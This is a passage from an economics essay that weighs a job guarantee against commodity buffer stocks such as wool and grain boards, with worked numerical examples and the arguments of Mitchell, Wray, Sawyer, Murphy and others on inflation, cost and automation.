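Critics reply that workers who no longer fear unemployment will demand higher pay. Wray answers with the example of a worker who earns $13,000 when the guaranteed job pays $12,500. If she demands $13,500 and her employer fires her, she loses only $500 a year. If she gets the raise and then demands $14,000, she risks losing $1,000. Each demand is riskier than the last, so Wray expects pay to jump once rather than keep rising. He concedes that she might expect to find another job at $13,000 instead of having to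 take the guaranteed one, and he has to assume that pay roughly follows productivity to rule this out. The example is not enough to show whether inflation would stay low.

The pool should then grow in slumps and shrink in booms without the government having to forecast either. Because the pool's size keeps changing, Mitchell accepted that staffing essential services entirely from it would be unwise, and that projects needing a minimum number of people might struggle in a boom. He suggested work such as planting forests, stabilising sand dunes and helping with community sport. He also expected some skilled workers who lost their jobs to live on their redundancy pay and wait for a job like their old one instead of joining.

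Finally, employers should find people in the pool easier to hire than the unemployed. Mitchell thought workers in the pool would keep basic habits such as punctuality, and Wray added that they would have recent work records. But a full-time guaranteed job leaves less time to look for a better one, and Mitchell himself called such a job "possibly stigmatized". Wray proposed paying people the guaranteed wage for perhaps their first six weeks while they looked for work full-time. He and Mitchell were reasoning from how employers generally behave, since they had no results from a scheme of this kind.

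### One cycle with a hundred workers

Suppose a country of 100 workers starts a job guarantee at the peak of a boom, when everyone has an ordinary job at $1,000 a week. The guaranteed wage is $500 a week. In the slump that follows, 6 people move into guaranteed jobs, and in the next boom 4 of them return to ordinary jobs.

Mitchell tracks the pool with the buffer employment ratio, which is the number of people in guaranteed jobs divided by total employment. Total employment stays at 100 here, so the ratio as a percentage equals the number of people in guaranteed jobs.

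| Stage | Ordinary jobs | Pool | Buffer employment ratio | Total weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme opens | 100 | 0 | 0% | $100,000 |
| Slump | 94 | 6 | 6% | $97,000 |
| Boom | 98 | 2 | 2% | $99,000 |
| Government cuts demand | 96 | 4 | 4% | $98,000 |

Without the guarantee, total weekly pay in the slump would have fallen to $94,000, and shops would have lost more trade. The guarantee halves the fall in pay but doesn't prevent the slump, and the six people who lost their jobs are living on half their former wages.

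The last row of the table depends on what happens to prices in the boom. By then only two people remain in the pool, and few employers need their skills. Firms with vacancies bid for one another's staff instead, so wages and prices start to climb. Suppose experience shows that inflation holds steady when four people are in the pool. Mitchell calls that ratio, 4 per cent in this case, the NAIBER, or non-accelerating inflation buffer employment ratio. It plays the same role as the NAIRU does for a central bank today, except that the people who hold wages down are employed.

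To get back to 4 per cent, the government raises taxes. Households buy less, so firms lay off two workers, who move into the pool.

### Refilling the pool

The pool therefore fills automatically in a slump, but in a boom the government has to refill it by reducing demand. Mitchell acknowledged this in 1998, writing that his model controls inflation in "much the same way as monetarism", the doctrine he was trying to replace, which fights inflation by restraining money and demand. He quoted a private letter in which Mosler warned that "old fashioned inflation can follow" if the government doesn't respond to a shrinking pool by reducing demand.

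In his paper, Mosler compares an empty pool to a gold standard without gold. The danger builds up before the pool is empty, because the workers still in it are the ones employers value least. Eventually, tax cuts or extra spending might only raise prices without moving any of them into private jobs. Mosler suggests that the government could cut spending, raise taxes, change interest rates or offer tax breaks for saving until a private slowdown sent people back to the pool. If voters found that too painful, it could combine a tighter budget with a higher guaranteed wage, accepting that prices had already risen.

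This is an advantage over a commodity board. A grain board that has sold all its grain has to wait for a better harvest, which is why Townsend could prove that its scheme must eventually fail. A government that runs short of people in guaranteed jobs can get more by reducing demand for other labour. But some people then lose better-paid jobs, and the government has to be willing to do this during a boom, when the policy will be least popular. Mitchell and Mosler acknowledged that the guaranteed wage can steady other prices only if the government restrains private wage and price increases.

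Nobody knows how large the pool would have to be. Mosler thought the argument over its size would resemble the one over the natural rate of unemployment. He and Mitchell expected a person in the pool to hold down wages more effectively than an unemployed person does, because employers would be more willing to hire from the pool. But the guarantee would also weaken restraint on wages, because losing a job is less frightening when another is on offer. Economists can't estimate a NAIBER (the share of total employment in the pool at which inflation is stable) from data until some country runs a scheme like this.

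Mitchell admitted that a larger pool also lowers overall productivity growth, because it moves people out of more productive private work. If a worker in an ordinary job produces goods worth $1,200 a week and a worker in the pool produces $600, a tax rise that takes the pool from two workers in every hundred to four lowers average output per worker from $1,188 to $1,176, or 1 per cent. This loss happens once, but growth slows afterwards if work in the pool improves more slowly than work in firms, or if firms become less efficient as they produce less, which Mitchell thought possible. A large pool may also cause trouble with foreign trade, but a small one leaves the economy open to inflation.

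The same tax rise without a job guarantee would have left two people producing nothing, so this is a weak reason to prefer unemployment, though a better one to keep the pool small. Mitchell suggested an incomes policy, meaning official limits on pay rises, to hold down inflation with fewer people in the pool. He left its design for later work.

### Does MMT need a job guarantee?

Many MMT economists regard the job guarantee as part of the theory itself, a view that became the subject of a public quarrel in Britain in April 2026. Richard Murphy, an accountant who has done much to popularise MMT there, had criticised the policy on his blog, Tax Research UK. Patricia Pino replied on behalf of MMT UK, a research group that had just proposed a British scheme and promoted it with a film, *The Case for a UK Job Guarantee* (2026).

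Pino (2026), in *MMTUK and the job guarantee*, argued that the state creates the need for paid work by demanding taxes in its own currency. In her view, a state that then leaves people without jobs denies them the means to pay a tax it imposed. She also argued that without a job guarantee, a government following MMT can control inflation only by keeping some people unemployed, as central banks do now, or by judging public spending so exactly that full employment never sets off inflation, which she said no government has ever managed.

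In Tax Research UK's *The Job Guarantee is not an MMT panacea* (2026), Murphy disputed the argument that the need to pay taxes creates a need for jobs in particular, since people also get money from pensions, benefits and interest. One of his readers added that the argument would support a basic income just as well. Murphy also pointed out that a government could reject MMT entirely and still offer guaranteed jobs as part of its social security system.

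An earlier critique, Mainly Macro's *Mainly for economists* (2017), similarly distinguished guaranteed jobs as insurance against a recession, which it welcomed, from the MMT claim that a permanent scheme could end involuntary unemployment without causing inflation.

Murphy is right that MMT doesn't logically require a job guarantee. Pino's point about inflation is harder to answer. But Pino also wants full employment, through public investment, and has to explain what would restrain prices once the economy got there. Pino attributes most modern inflation to causes such as energy costs and market power rather than wages. That may be true of recent years, but it is weak evidence about an economy that has stayed at full employment for a decade. Pino makes the job guarantee sound more automatic than Mitchell and Mosler did. In their version, the government still has to judge when the pool is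 too small and how hard to cut demand, but when it misjudges, the people who lose their jobs can take a guaranteed one.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could run the scheme. Pino said local groups would design the jobs, and that Britain already runs a complicated health service. Murphy thought the comparison misleading, because a hospital provides defined treatments while a job guarantee has to keep inventing work for whoever turns up. In *The Job Guarantee and MMT* (2026), also on Tax Research UK, he imagined local officials keeping jobs ready for every taxidermist and redundant academic who might come in. He would rather hire people for long careers in housing, care and the health service, including half a million to fit buildings with renewable energy. Pino replied that such programmes need particular skills in particular places, so they always leave some people out. Murphy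 conceded that investment can't find a job for each person, but said its purpose is to create enough demand for full employment.

Murphy also raised the fear that governments would make the jobs compulsory, and De Schutter took that fear seriously. The early American plans give some grounds for it. Wray said the jobs would be voluntary, but he considered replacing unemployment benefit with them, and Mosler expected the scheme to replace many welfare payments.

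On 22 April Murphy debated the job guarantee with Will Thomson, a Scottish-based economist and podcaster, who compared its place in MMT to that of collective ownership in Marxism. Murphy replied the next day in Tax Research UK's *Am I an MMT economist* (2026) that he would sooner stop calling himself an MMT economist than endorse the policy. He recalled that Mosler, one of MMT's inventors, had recently called him its most successful proponent in the world. Thomson softened his position in a comment under the post, writing that someone could reject the job guarantee and still be an MMT economist, though they might find it hard to fit in. Tcherneva's revision, published the same month, moved towards the permanent public services that Murphy wanted.

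## How a worker on a public payroll differs from a good in a warehouse

A wool board owns the bales in its warehouse, but a government running a job guarantee hires workers week by week, and they can leave when they like. Most other differences between the two buffers follow from this.

### What the money buys

The grain board in the earlier example paid $1,000 for 10 tonnes after a good harvest and got its $1,000 back in the drought. A government can't do this with labour, because unused hours of work can't be stored. At the £31,200 a year proposed in *A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK*, someone who stays in the pool for ten years costs £312,000 in wages, and the government can't recover any of that by selling the labour later. It also can't use last year's idle hours to fill this year's labour shortage.

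Unlike a good in a warehouse, a worker on a public payroll produces something while the government pays for her. Some of what she produces lasts, such as an insulated house or a flood bank, and some doesn't, such as an afternoon's company for a pensioner. In *Employer of last resort*, the British economist Malcolm Sawyer (2003) asked how the value of the work compares with the wage and with unemployment benefit. Suppose the guaranteed wage is $600 a week and the benefit it replaces is $300. If a worker's output is worth $450 a week, everyone else gives up $150 to support her, which is less than the benefit. If it is worth only $200, they give up $400, which is more. The two amounts are equal when her output is worth $300.

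Materials and supervisors raise the break-even point. If they cost $200 a week for each worker, the worker's output has to be worth $500 a week. Sawyer thought that including these costs might double estimates such as Wray's, which counted only wages. The break-even point would then be $900 a week, well above the wage.

Mitchell and Wray replied in *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort* (2005) that Sawyer was relying on market prices to measure value. A visit to a frail person who can't afford to pay for it has social value but no market price. They also argued that putting idle people to work is worthwhile as long as it brings any benefit at all. This is true of the workers' own time, if they would otherwise have been idle, but not of the supervisors and vans, which have other uses. The recurring wage therefore counts against the job guarantee on cost unless somebody organises the work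 well.

The job guarantee has an advantage in keeping workers employable. The American economist James K. Galbraith (2009), in *Financial and Monetary Issues as the Crisis Unfolds*, wrote that working keeps the buffer "fresh", and Sawyer allowed that people in the pool might deteriorate less than people on benefits. The blogger Ralph Musgrave (2013), in *Job Guarantee buffer stock nonsense*, objected that stored goods don't improve, so this advantage has nothing to do with buffer stocks. He favours some form of job guarantee and would simply say that it maintains work habits. His complaint about the label is fair, but it doesn't reduce the advantage. A bigger limit is that keeping Ruth punctual doesn't revive the demand for translators.

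### How fast each buffer fills

Mitchell and Mosler conceded that a guaranteed wage would draw in people who were not unemployed, even though it can't cause overproduction the way a high wool price does. There may be many of these people. Sawyer cited British figures for spring 2001, when 3.6 million people of working age wanted a job and 1.4 million were officially counted as unemployed. Watts and Mitchell (2026), in *The Sustainability of Full Employment under a Job Guarantee*, cite Australian research in which unemployment falls by only 6 when employment rises by 10, because the other 4 workers come from outside the labour force. A government that budgets only for the unemployed will therefore set aside too little. But hiring the extra workers isn't wasteful in the way that producing extra wool was, because they wanted jobs.

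Unlike a lasting surplus of grain, a lasting surplus of workers does not accumulate. Sawyer complained that calling the pool a stock confuses it with a flow, because the surplus of labour in any period is the gap between the hours people offer and the hours employers want. His point favours the job guarantee. When buyers in the earlier example switched to a substitute for grain, the board had to buy 20 tonnes every year and held 100 tonnes after five years. A government facing a lasting surplus of 20 workers employs 20 people in the first year and 20 in the fifth. Its yearly bill stays the same, and it never has a stockpile to unload on a weak market. If it closed the scheme after five years, 20 people would be looking for work.

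### How people leave the pool

A grain board decides when to sell its grain and at what price, but a government running a job guarantee doesn't sell its workers. Wray described the government as a dealer that can "make a market in labor" by buying at a fixed wage and selling at a mark-up, though it is the worker who receives the mark-up. In the earlier example of 100 workers, someone who moves from a $500 guaranteed job to a $1,000 private one keeps the extra $500, and the government stops paying the original $500. The government also doesn't have to find the worker a private employer.

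A job guarantee has no ceiling price of its own. Pragmatic Capitalism's *A job guarantee is not a price anchor, it's a price buoy* quotes the economist Robert LaJeunesse, who argued that buffer stocks set a floor under earnings and "do not create a wage ceiling". In a longer extract in Daily Kos' *Is the JG a Price Anchor?*, LaJeunesse predicted that firms short of staff would make existing employees work longer hours before hiring from the pool. He also said that commodity buffers don't cap prices either, which goes too far, since a grain board caps the price for as long as it has grain to sell.

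Mitchell and Wray argue that the threat of firms hiring from the job guarantee pool steadies wages. That threat is weak where people in the pool can't do the job, and it fades as the pool shrinks. heteconomist's *Job Guarantee as Nominal Price Anchor*, which supports the scheme, accepts that it steadies wages best in a slump, when the pool is largest.

### Who can run out of money

The wool corporation spent its fund and then borrowed until the Australian government stopped supporting it. A government that pays in its own currency can't run out of it, and critics of the job guarantee accept this. Murphy agreed in his debate with Thomson that the limits on such a government are resources, labour and inflation (his account is on Tax Research UK), and Sawyer agreed that it can always create the money it needs.

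In *Full Employment through Job Guarantee*, a longer version of their reply, Mitchell and Wray (2005) add the condition that the exchange rate must float. A government that promises to swap its currency for dollars at a fixed rate can run out of dollars. They also say that a legislature can impose a financial limit on itself, as the US Congress does with its ceiling on federal debt.

Sawyer shared Aspromourgos's worry that the public might not want to hold the new money created to pay for a deficit. Base money, meaning cash and the deposits that banks hold at the central bank, was under 4 per cent of GDP in Britain when he wrote. Paying for a deficit of 2 per cent of GDP with new money alone would increase base money by half in a year, and the unwanted money might push up share and house prices. Mitchell and Wray replied that central banks routinely sell bonds to take surplus deposits out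 of the banking system.

Later experience supports them on this point, since the Bank of England multiplied base money several times after 2009 and inflation was only moderate over the following decade. But selling bonds doesn't undo the spending, which still raises prices once firms can't supply more.

The government can therefore run short of materials and skilled workers. It can always pay 10,000 people to insulate houses, but it may not find enough insulation, or enough electricians to make the houses safe first. Both are probably available in a deep recession, but in a boom the programme would compete with private builders for them.

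If the scheme raises spending on imports, the currency may also fall, making imports more expensive. Mitchell and Wray cite research suggesting that when import prices in Australia rise by 10 per cent, people buy only about 5 per cent less, so the import bill rises by about 4.5 per cent. They expect exports to grow enough to make up for this, and they accept more expensive imports as a cost. People who buy imported goods would therefore bear some of the scheme's cost, even though a floating currency protects the government from default.

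Like the wool corporation, a US state or a euro country cannot create the money it spends. If a state with 5 million workers ran its own scheme at $15 an hour and 5 per cent of them joined the pool in a slump, their full-time wages would come to $7.8 billion a year, just as the slump was cutting the state's tax receipts. Spain could borrow, and the European Central Bank could hold down its borrowing costs by buying Spanish bonds, but that would be the bank's decision. This is why Tcherneva's 2018 plan had the federal government pay while local bodies ran the projects, and why Watts and Mitchell want the same arrangement.

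Solvency does less to distinguish a job guarantee from a commodity buffer stock than advocates sometimes imply. Australia issued its own currency in 1991, so it could have kept buying wool. It stopped because supporting the price had become too costly to defend, and a government could end a job guarantee for the same reason.

### Speculators

Speculators in Salant's model can buy a government's entire stockpile of oil in a day because they can store the oil until its price rises. An employer who hired the entire pool of workers in the hope that wages would rise would have to pay them every week while waiting. If wages did rise, the workers would ask for more or leave, so the employer would have nothing to resell. Mitchell and Wray make the related point that private firms can't afford to "inventory" workers they don't need yet.

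A sudden rush to hire everyone in the pool would be good for the job guarantee, unlike a rush to buy everything in a warehouse, because the government wants private employers to hire these workers. Speculators could still attack a fixed exchange rate, but Mitchell and Wray require a floating rate, which removes that target.

### Refusing, quitting and voting

Unlike a bale of wool, a worker can refuse to join a buffer stock. Sawyer pointed out that the scheme works best as a buffer when workers have little choice. If people can turn down jobs without penalty, some will stay out of the pool, and the government can't promise that everyone who is out of work is in it. One early plan by Mitchell and Martin Watts would have abolished unemployment benefit, and Sawyer asked what would then happen to someone who had no transport, or who objected to a military job on ethical grounds. The voluntary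 schemes that most advocates now propose avoid this problem, but they make the buffer less complete.

Workers can also leave, and Sawyer noted that they would have to be free to do so without notice so that private employers could hire them quickly. These sudden departures would make the public projects harder to run.

Another difference is that workers vote. Mitchell, in *Exploring the essence of MMT*, blames the wool collapse on greedy growers and on outsourcing by the government, and says neither applies to a job guarantee. Unlike the growers, who set their own price after 1987, people in the pool would not set their own wage. But they would help elect the politicians who set it, as would low-paid private workers whose wages rise with it. Wray expected "obvious pressures by labor" to raise the guaranteed wage. He thought raising it would only reflect inflation that had already happened,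 which is true only if the raises don't exceed that inflation.

Domestic employers would resist a higher guaranteed wage. The wool scheme faced little opposition of this kind because Australia exported nearly all its wool, so the mills that paid the higher price had no votes there. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, so political pressure doesn't always push a wage floor up. A guaranteed wage frozen in the same way would provide a steady anchor for prices, but the people living on it would be able to buy less over time.

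Employers might oppose the scheme. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued in 1943 that business leaders would resist lasting full employment because the threat of dismissal would lose its force. Watts and Mitchell reply that labour is much weaker now, with union membership in Australia down from 51.6 per cent of employees in 1976 to 12.5 per cent in 2022. They add that firms happily take public money for roads and research. But firms that welcome this money may still object to the government offering their staff another job.

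Advocates disagree about how much workers' wishes should shape the scheme. Tcherneva now wants guaranteed jobs to come with public health insurance, paid leave, free childcare and the right to organise, and to pay the going rate where one exists. Each improvement gives people less reason to leave for a private job, which makes the pool harder to run as a buffer. Mitchell, in *UN Report on employment guarantees misses the essential points about buffer stock*, insists that he designed the scheme as a framework for stable prices, not a job-creation programme.

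### Sawyer's other objections and the reply

Sawyer also argued that a buffer stock needs a uniform good with a uniform price, and that labour is "far from homogenous". The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because wool varies too, and the Australian corporation had to set a price for each grade and often got it wrong. A job guarantee avoids that mistake by paying everyone the same wage, but that wage directly supports only the pay of unskilled workers. Mitchell and Wray never answered this point directly, though they came closest when they described the pool as "a fixed-price stock of working labor" from which employers can recruit.

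The pool's members would also keep changing. In the United States in 2000, 45 per cent of the unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks and only 11 per cent for 27 weeks or more. Sawyer estimated that about half of the people who became unemployed in Britain left unemployment within six weeks, too soon for training in a particular job to be much use. Mitchell and Wray drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who expect to find work quickly would rather search full-time than take a low-paid guaranteed job, so administrators would mostly deal with those who stay longer. That would make the scheme easier to run, but many of the short-term unemployed would never enter the buffer.

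Mitchell himself warned against staffing essential services entirely from the pool. Sawyer went further, arguing that guaranteed jobs would have to start at short notice in a slump, without much equipment or training, which he thought ruled out most of the jobs advocates had suggested.

Mitchell and Wray answered by dividing the pool into a stable core and a fluctuating part. The core would provide regular services, such as shopping for frail people, and the government would keep a list of optional projects for the rest. They guessed that in the United States about 2 million places in a pool of 8 million would fluctuate, based partly on the recession of 2001, which eliminated fewer than 3 million private jobs. The recession that began in December 2007 eliminated more than 8 million, and the pandemic eliminated about 22 million in two months of 2020, so the fluctuating part could be far larger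 than they allowed for. A well-run wool scheme would also have no such core, because a stockpile that never shrank would be a sign of failure.

Sawyer and Musgrave argued that unemployment benefit already works as a buffer. It sets a floor under wages, because few people will work for less than they can get without working, and employers can hire from the unemployed just as they could from a job guarantee's pool. Musgrave added that minimum wage laws supply the rest of the wage floor. Mitchell and Wray replied that employers prefer applicants who are already working. The existing floor also has gaps, because benefits run out and often exclude people who have never had a job, and a minimum wage doesn't help people no one will hire. Sawyer and Musgrave's argument is therefore strongest for countries with generous, lasting benefits, where a job guarantee would change least.

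### Inflation with people still in the pool

In a second post, *Job Guarantee buffer stock nonsense*, Musgrave (2018) argues that inflation can take off while about 5 per cent of the workforce is still unemployed, which in Britain means more than a million people. As unemployment falls, employers are less likely to find the right kind of worker nearby. A wheat board doesn't have this problem, because it can sell whatever wheat it has left to hold the price down.

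Commodity stocks can fail in the same way, though less often. A mill that needed very fine wool in 1990 got little help from a stockpile made up largely of middle grades. But wheat is easier to move than people, and a pool of translators like Ruth would do little for a builder who needs kitchen fitters.

Most of this is also true in Mitchell's own model. In the example of 100 workers, inflation held steady only when four people were in the pool, so the government could not safely release those four. A grain board in the same position would have to stop selling while it still had grain in store.

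Musgrave also doubted that the floor does much in an ordinary slump. He cited the economist Truman Bewley's finding that employers rarely cut pay in recessions because of the ill will it causes. Without a board, the price of grain would have dropped from $100 to $90, but most wages would have stayed where they were. Bewley's finding applies better to people who keep their jobs than to people who lose them. Ruth's old agency may never have cut her pay, but her next employer doesn't have to match it, so the floor could matter a good deal to her.

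Musgrave thought a job guarantee could raise employment without raising inflation if the pay was modest enough that workers kept looking for ordinary jobs as hard as they had when unemployed. Tcherneva's more generous jobs would not meet that condition.

### The two buffers side by side

| Feature | Commodity board | Job guarantee | Effect on the job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Buys a bale once and can sell it later | Pays the wage every week and keeps only the work done | Hurts, unless the work is valuable |
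| Condition | Goods keep or spoil | People keep their work habits | Helps |
| New supply | A high floor brings more production | The offer draws in people who had stopped looking | Raises the cost, but gives jobs to people who want them |
| Lasting surplus | Stockpile grows every year | Pool stays as large as the surplus | Helps |
| Release | Board sells at its ceiling price | Workers leave for better offers | Helps the budget, but sets no ceiling on wages |
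| Usable reserve | Can sell almost all of it | Inflation may start with many people still in the pool | Hurts |
| Variety | Sets a price for each grade | Pays everyone the same wage | Simpler, but gives skilled pay no direct support |
| Money | Can run out of credit | A currency issuer can't run out, but a US state or euro country can | Helps if the national government issues the currency |
| Speculation | Traders can buy out the store | Nobody can hoard workers for resale | Helps |
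| Consent | Goods have no say, though sellers lobby | Workers can refuse, quit, organise and vote | Hurts it as a buffer, but protects the workers |

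## Whether the guaranteed wage would steady prices, before and after automation

A job guarantee is meant to steady prices in general through one fixed wage, whereas a grain board tries to steady the price of the grain it buys. MMT UK's plan, *A counter inflationary job guarantee for the UK*, relies on the fixed wage, rather than the threat of unemployment, to control inflation.

The guaranteed wage could steady prices in two ways. Because pay is a cost to firms, fixing the lowest wage may keep other wages, and the prices based on them, from drifting far. Employers whose staff ask for too much can also hire from the job guarantee pool. Several economists who share MMT's goal of full employment doubted both effects long before AI became a common concern.

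### A fixed wage at the bottom

Sawyer concluded that a job guarantee might cause no more inflation than existing policy but would be no better at preventing it. His reasoning starts from economists' disagreement about why inflation rises when unemployment gets low. Some blame frictions in hiring. If they are right, a guarantee changes little unless employers find people in guaranteed jobs easier to hire than the unemployed. Others think workers push for more pay once they stop fearing unemployment. A guarantee would strengthen those workers' bargaining position, because a guaranteed job pays better than benefits. Sawyer himself put most weight on a shortage of factories and equipment, which a guarantee would not relieve.

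He also questioned whether the anchor requires guaranteed jobs. In his model, workers' pay depends on the level of unemployment benefit, and firms set prices in proportion to pay. Freezing the benefit would therefore steady prices just as well as freezing a guaranteed wage, and freezing the minimum wage should too. The United States has come close to testing this by leaving its federal minimum wage unchanged for years, yet consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022. By then few Americans earned as little as the minimum, so it had almost no effect on other pay. A guaranteed wage of $15 or $20 would have a stronger effect, but only until inflation raised other wages well above it.

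Mitchell and Wray replied in *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort* that a job guarantee can cause a one-time rise in prices, not continuing inflation. The lowest-paying employers have to match the guaranteed wage and raise their prices, but the government never bids higher to keep its workers, so the increases stop there.

The size of that single rise would depend on whether better-paid workers also get raises. The British plan's £15 an hour is 18 per cent above the legal minimum of £12.71 that applied from April 2026. If the workers it affects earn a tenth of all pay and get 10 per cent more on average, and wages make up 60 per cent of firms' costs, prices rise by 0.6 per cent. If all the better-paid workers also get 10 per cent to keep their lead, prices rise by 6 per cent, and the guaranteed wage buys less than the government intended.

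Raising the guaranteed wage to make up for inflation could set off more inflation. Mitchell and Wray accept that a guaranteed wage that rose automatically with prices could make inflation harder to control than it is now, and they call such indexing poor design. After every bout of inflation, whatever its cause, a government would have to choose between risking more inflation and letting workers in guaranteed jobs grow poorer.

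Sawyer also worried about the extra spending, since people in the pool would spend their wages and the projects would need materials and supervisors. Mitchell and Wray answered that a government could raise taxes at the same time. In *Buffer stocks and price stability*, a draft textbook chapter, Mitchell added that firms with idle capacity would rather sell more than raise prices and risk losing customers. This is reasonable in a slump. Mitchell and Wray went further and claimed that the guarantee can sustain full employment without inflation at any level of demand, although a paragraph earlier they had conceded that "inflation can still result" if the government does not restrain demand. The concession is more consistent with the rest of their argument.

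### The cost of losing a job

The worry about emboldened workers is easier to judge with numbers. *Political Aspects of 'Buffer Stock' Employment* (Kriesler, Halevi and Setterfield, 2020) calculates a worker's expected cost of losing a job as the chance of losing it, times the weeks until the next ordinary job, times the pay lost in each of those weeks. Watts and Mitchell restated this formula in August 2026 to attack it.

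A worker might earn $1,200 a week, have a 10 per cent chance of losing the job this year and need 26 weeks to find another. If the only fallback is a benefit of $400 a week, the worker would lose $800 a week, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 26 × $800, or $2,080. If the fallback is a guaranteed job at $1,000 a week, the expected loss is 0.10 × 26 × $200, or $520.

| Fallback | Chance of losing the job | Weeks until the next one | Weekly pay lost | Expected cost | People out of ordinary work per 100 in it |
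|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of $400 | 10% | 26 | $800 | $2,080 | 5 |
| Guaranteed wage of $600 | 10% | 26 | $600 | $1,560 | 5 |
| Guaranteed wage of $1,000 | 10% | 26 | $200 | $520 | 5 |
| Guaranteed wage of $1,000, fewer ordinary jobs | 20% | 52 | $200 | $2,080 | 20 |

The last column is calculated from the same figures. If a tenth of ordinary workers lose their jobs each year and are out of ordinary work for half a year, 5 people are without it at any time for every 100 who have it.

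Kriesler and colleagues infer that the pool would have to be larger than the number of unemployed people it replaced. If fear of dismissal keeps pay claims moderate, and a guaranteed wage of $1,000 a week removes three-quarters of that fear, the fear has to be restored some other way to keep claims moderate. Cutting the number of ordinary jobs would restore it, because people would lose them more often and wait longer for another. In the last row, both the chance of losing a job and the wait for another have doubled, and the pool is four times as large. Mitchell calls the pool's share of employment at which inflation is stable the NAIBER. In this case it is above the NAIRU, and the difference consists of people who could have had ordinary jobs. A lower guaranteed wage would need a smaller pool, about 7 people for every 100 ordinary workers at $600 a week.

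These sums exclude the shame and isolation of unemployment, which a guaranteed job would largely remove. That is a good reason to want a job guarantee, but it further weakens the fear of losing a job.

Advocates answer that people in the pool make better replacements than the unemployed, so employers are more likely to swap existing workers for them. Kriesler and colleagues doubt this, partly because employers may come to hold a guaranteed job against applicants, as they now do unemployment. They add that if advocates are right, people would also leave the pool sooner, and they call the net effect uncertain. If the pool's size is constant, the two effects should cancel, because arrivals must match departures. If the chance of losing a job doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the wait in the pool halves from 26 weeks to 13, and the expected cost to the worker is still $520.

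But the formula leaves out part of the advocates' argument. Kriesler and colleagues assume that a worker's behavior doesn't affect the chance of dismissal. Mitchell and Wray have in mind an employer who refuses a large pay claim because someone in the pool could do the work, and a worker who knows this and asks for less. The threat of replacement can restrain pay even if employers seldom carry it out. Whether it would outweigh the smaller loss of income from dismissal depends on how people bargain, which can't be settled with the formula.

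### Watts and Mitchell's reply

Watts and Mitchell object that the critics compare unlike things, since the NAIRU is a share of the labour force and the NAIBER is a share of total employment. They are right, but the choice of denominator makes little difference. In a labour force of 100 with 5 people in the pool and 3 between jobs, the pool is 5.0 per cent of the labour force and 5.2 per cent of total employment.

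Supporters of the guarantee also argue that a larger pool need not mean fewer ordinary jobs. The offer of work brings in people who had stopped looking, so the labour force might grow from 100 to 104, and the pool could then rise from 5 to 9 without anyone losing an ordinary job. This is a fair point, but their related argument, that people in the pool spend more than they did when living on benefits and so create private jobs, is weaker. The critics asked how many ordinary jobs an economy can have before pay and prices accelerate, and extra spending doesn't by itself raise that number.

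Most of their case rests on the decline in workers' bargaining power. Australia lost 333,100 working days to industrial disputes in the March 1985 figures and 37,100 in those for September 2023. After the pandemic, with the borders closed, Australian unemployment fell to its lowest in 50 years, yet money wages grew at record low rates and then fell behind prices. If workers can't win rises even then, a guarantee is unlikely to start a wage spiral. But the same evidence counts against the claim that the guaranteed wage would anchor prices, because prices rose in those years without any push from wages, and a pool of workers that restrained wages would have done little to stop them.

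Better evidence for the pool comes from a study of Australian inflation between 1978 and 2013 that Watts and Mitchell cite. Short-term unemployment held inflation down more than total unemployment did, and people who had jobs but wanted more hours held it down separately. Employers apparently pay more attention to spare workers who have kept in practice, as people in the pool would. But a firm can give its own part-timers longer hours without recruiting anyone, which is easier than hiring from the pool.

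Advocates also want different things from the guarantee. Watts and Mitchell expect little inflation because workers have little bargaining power, whereas Tcherneva wants the guarantee to give them more and calls its pressure on private employers "a feature, not a bug". Her example is an Uber driver who can switch to community transport with regular hours, full benefits and a living wage, so that Uber's rivals have to improve their terms as well. She may be right that employers should offer better terms, but the more bargaining power the guarantee gives workers, the less reason Watts and Mitchell have to expect steady prices.

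Kriesler and colleagues suggest adding a social bargain, in which unions moderate pay claims in return for a say over their working conditions. Australia had one in the 1980s, the Accord between the Labor government and the unions. It kept inflation and unemployment low even when the currency fell, though employers kept investment low despite high profits. Watts and Mitchell think a well-designed bargain would allow a smaller pool, but don't consider it essential.

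### Whether the government would refill the pool

Both sides agree that a government would sometimes have to cut demand to refill the pool. Mejia and Albrecht (2025), in *On Price Stability with a Job Guarantee*, doubt that it would do so. They add a job guarantee to a standard model of why politicians tolerate inflation. In the model, the government promises to raise taxes whenever the pool gets too small, but it doesn't follow through because voters prefer ordinary jobs to guaranteed ones. Employers and workers expect this, so they build higher inflation into prices and pay from the start. Mejia and Albrecht conclude that the guarantee does nothing to steady prices as long as politicians can decide case by case.

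Mejia and Albrecht's result comes largely from replacing unemployment with the pool in the older model, so the old problem unsurprisingly returns. It might be milder if voters mind a larger pool less than higher unemployment, because the government would then have less reason to break its promise. Mejia and Albrecht prefer a rule under which the authorities keep total spending in the economy, measured in money, on a set path. That rule could run alongside a job guarantee.

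### When wages are a small part of costs

Labour has so far been the main cost of most goods, but automation reduces its share. In the simplest account of pricing, a firm adds a fixed percentage to the wages it pays for each item, so a 10 per cent pay rise raises the price by 10 per cent. If a chair takes $30 of wages and $20 of machinery, software and energy, the same pay rise adds $3 to a cost of $50, or 6 per cent. If the firm then automates until wages are $10 and the rest is $40, the pay rise adds $1, or 2 per cent. A guarantee that held wages constant would then steady only a fifth of the chair's cost. A 10 per cent rise in the price of machinery, software and energy would add 8 per cent to the cost, up from 4 per cent.

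This first effect understates the influence of wages, because the makers of machines also buy goods and pay staff. If they raise their charges in line with other prices, the price rise grows from 2 per cent to 3.6 per cent, then 4.9 per cent, and eventually the full 10 per cent. At the old labour share, it reaches 9.4 per cent by the third round. So wages still set the level of prices in an automated economy, but slowly, and only if the owners of machines raise their charges no faster than other prices rise.

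Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, give an equation for what happens to prices when those owners get more. In their model, firms can do some tasks with machines and others only with people. If pay stays fixed and the cost of using machines rises by 10 per cent relative to other prices, the general price level rises by 6.6 per cent when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, and by 46 per cent when they do 80 per cent. The effect grows because more expensive machines raise the price of goods, which in turn raises the price of new machines. If machines instead become 10 per cent more productive, prices fall by 6 per cent in the first economy and by 32 per cent in the second. Prices in a heavily automated economy would stay tied to the guaranteed wage, but they could swing widely around it.

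### Buying software instead of hiring

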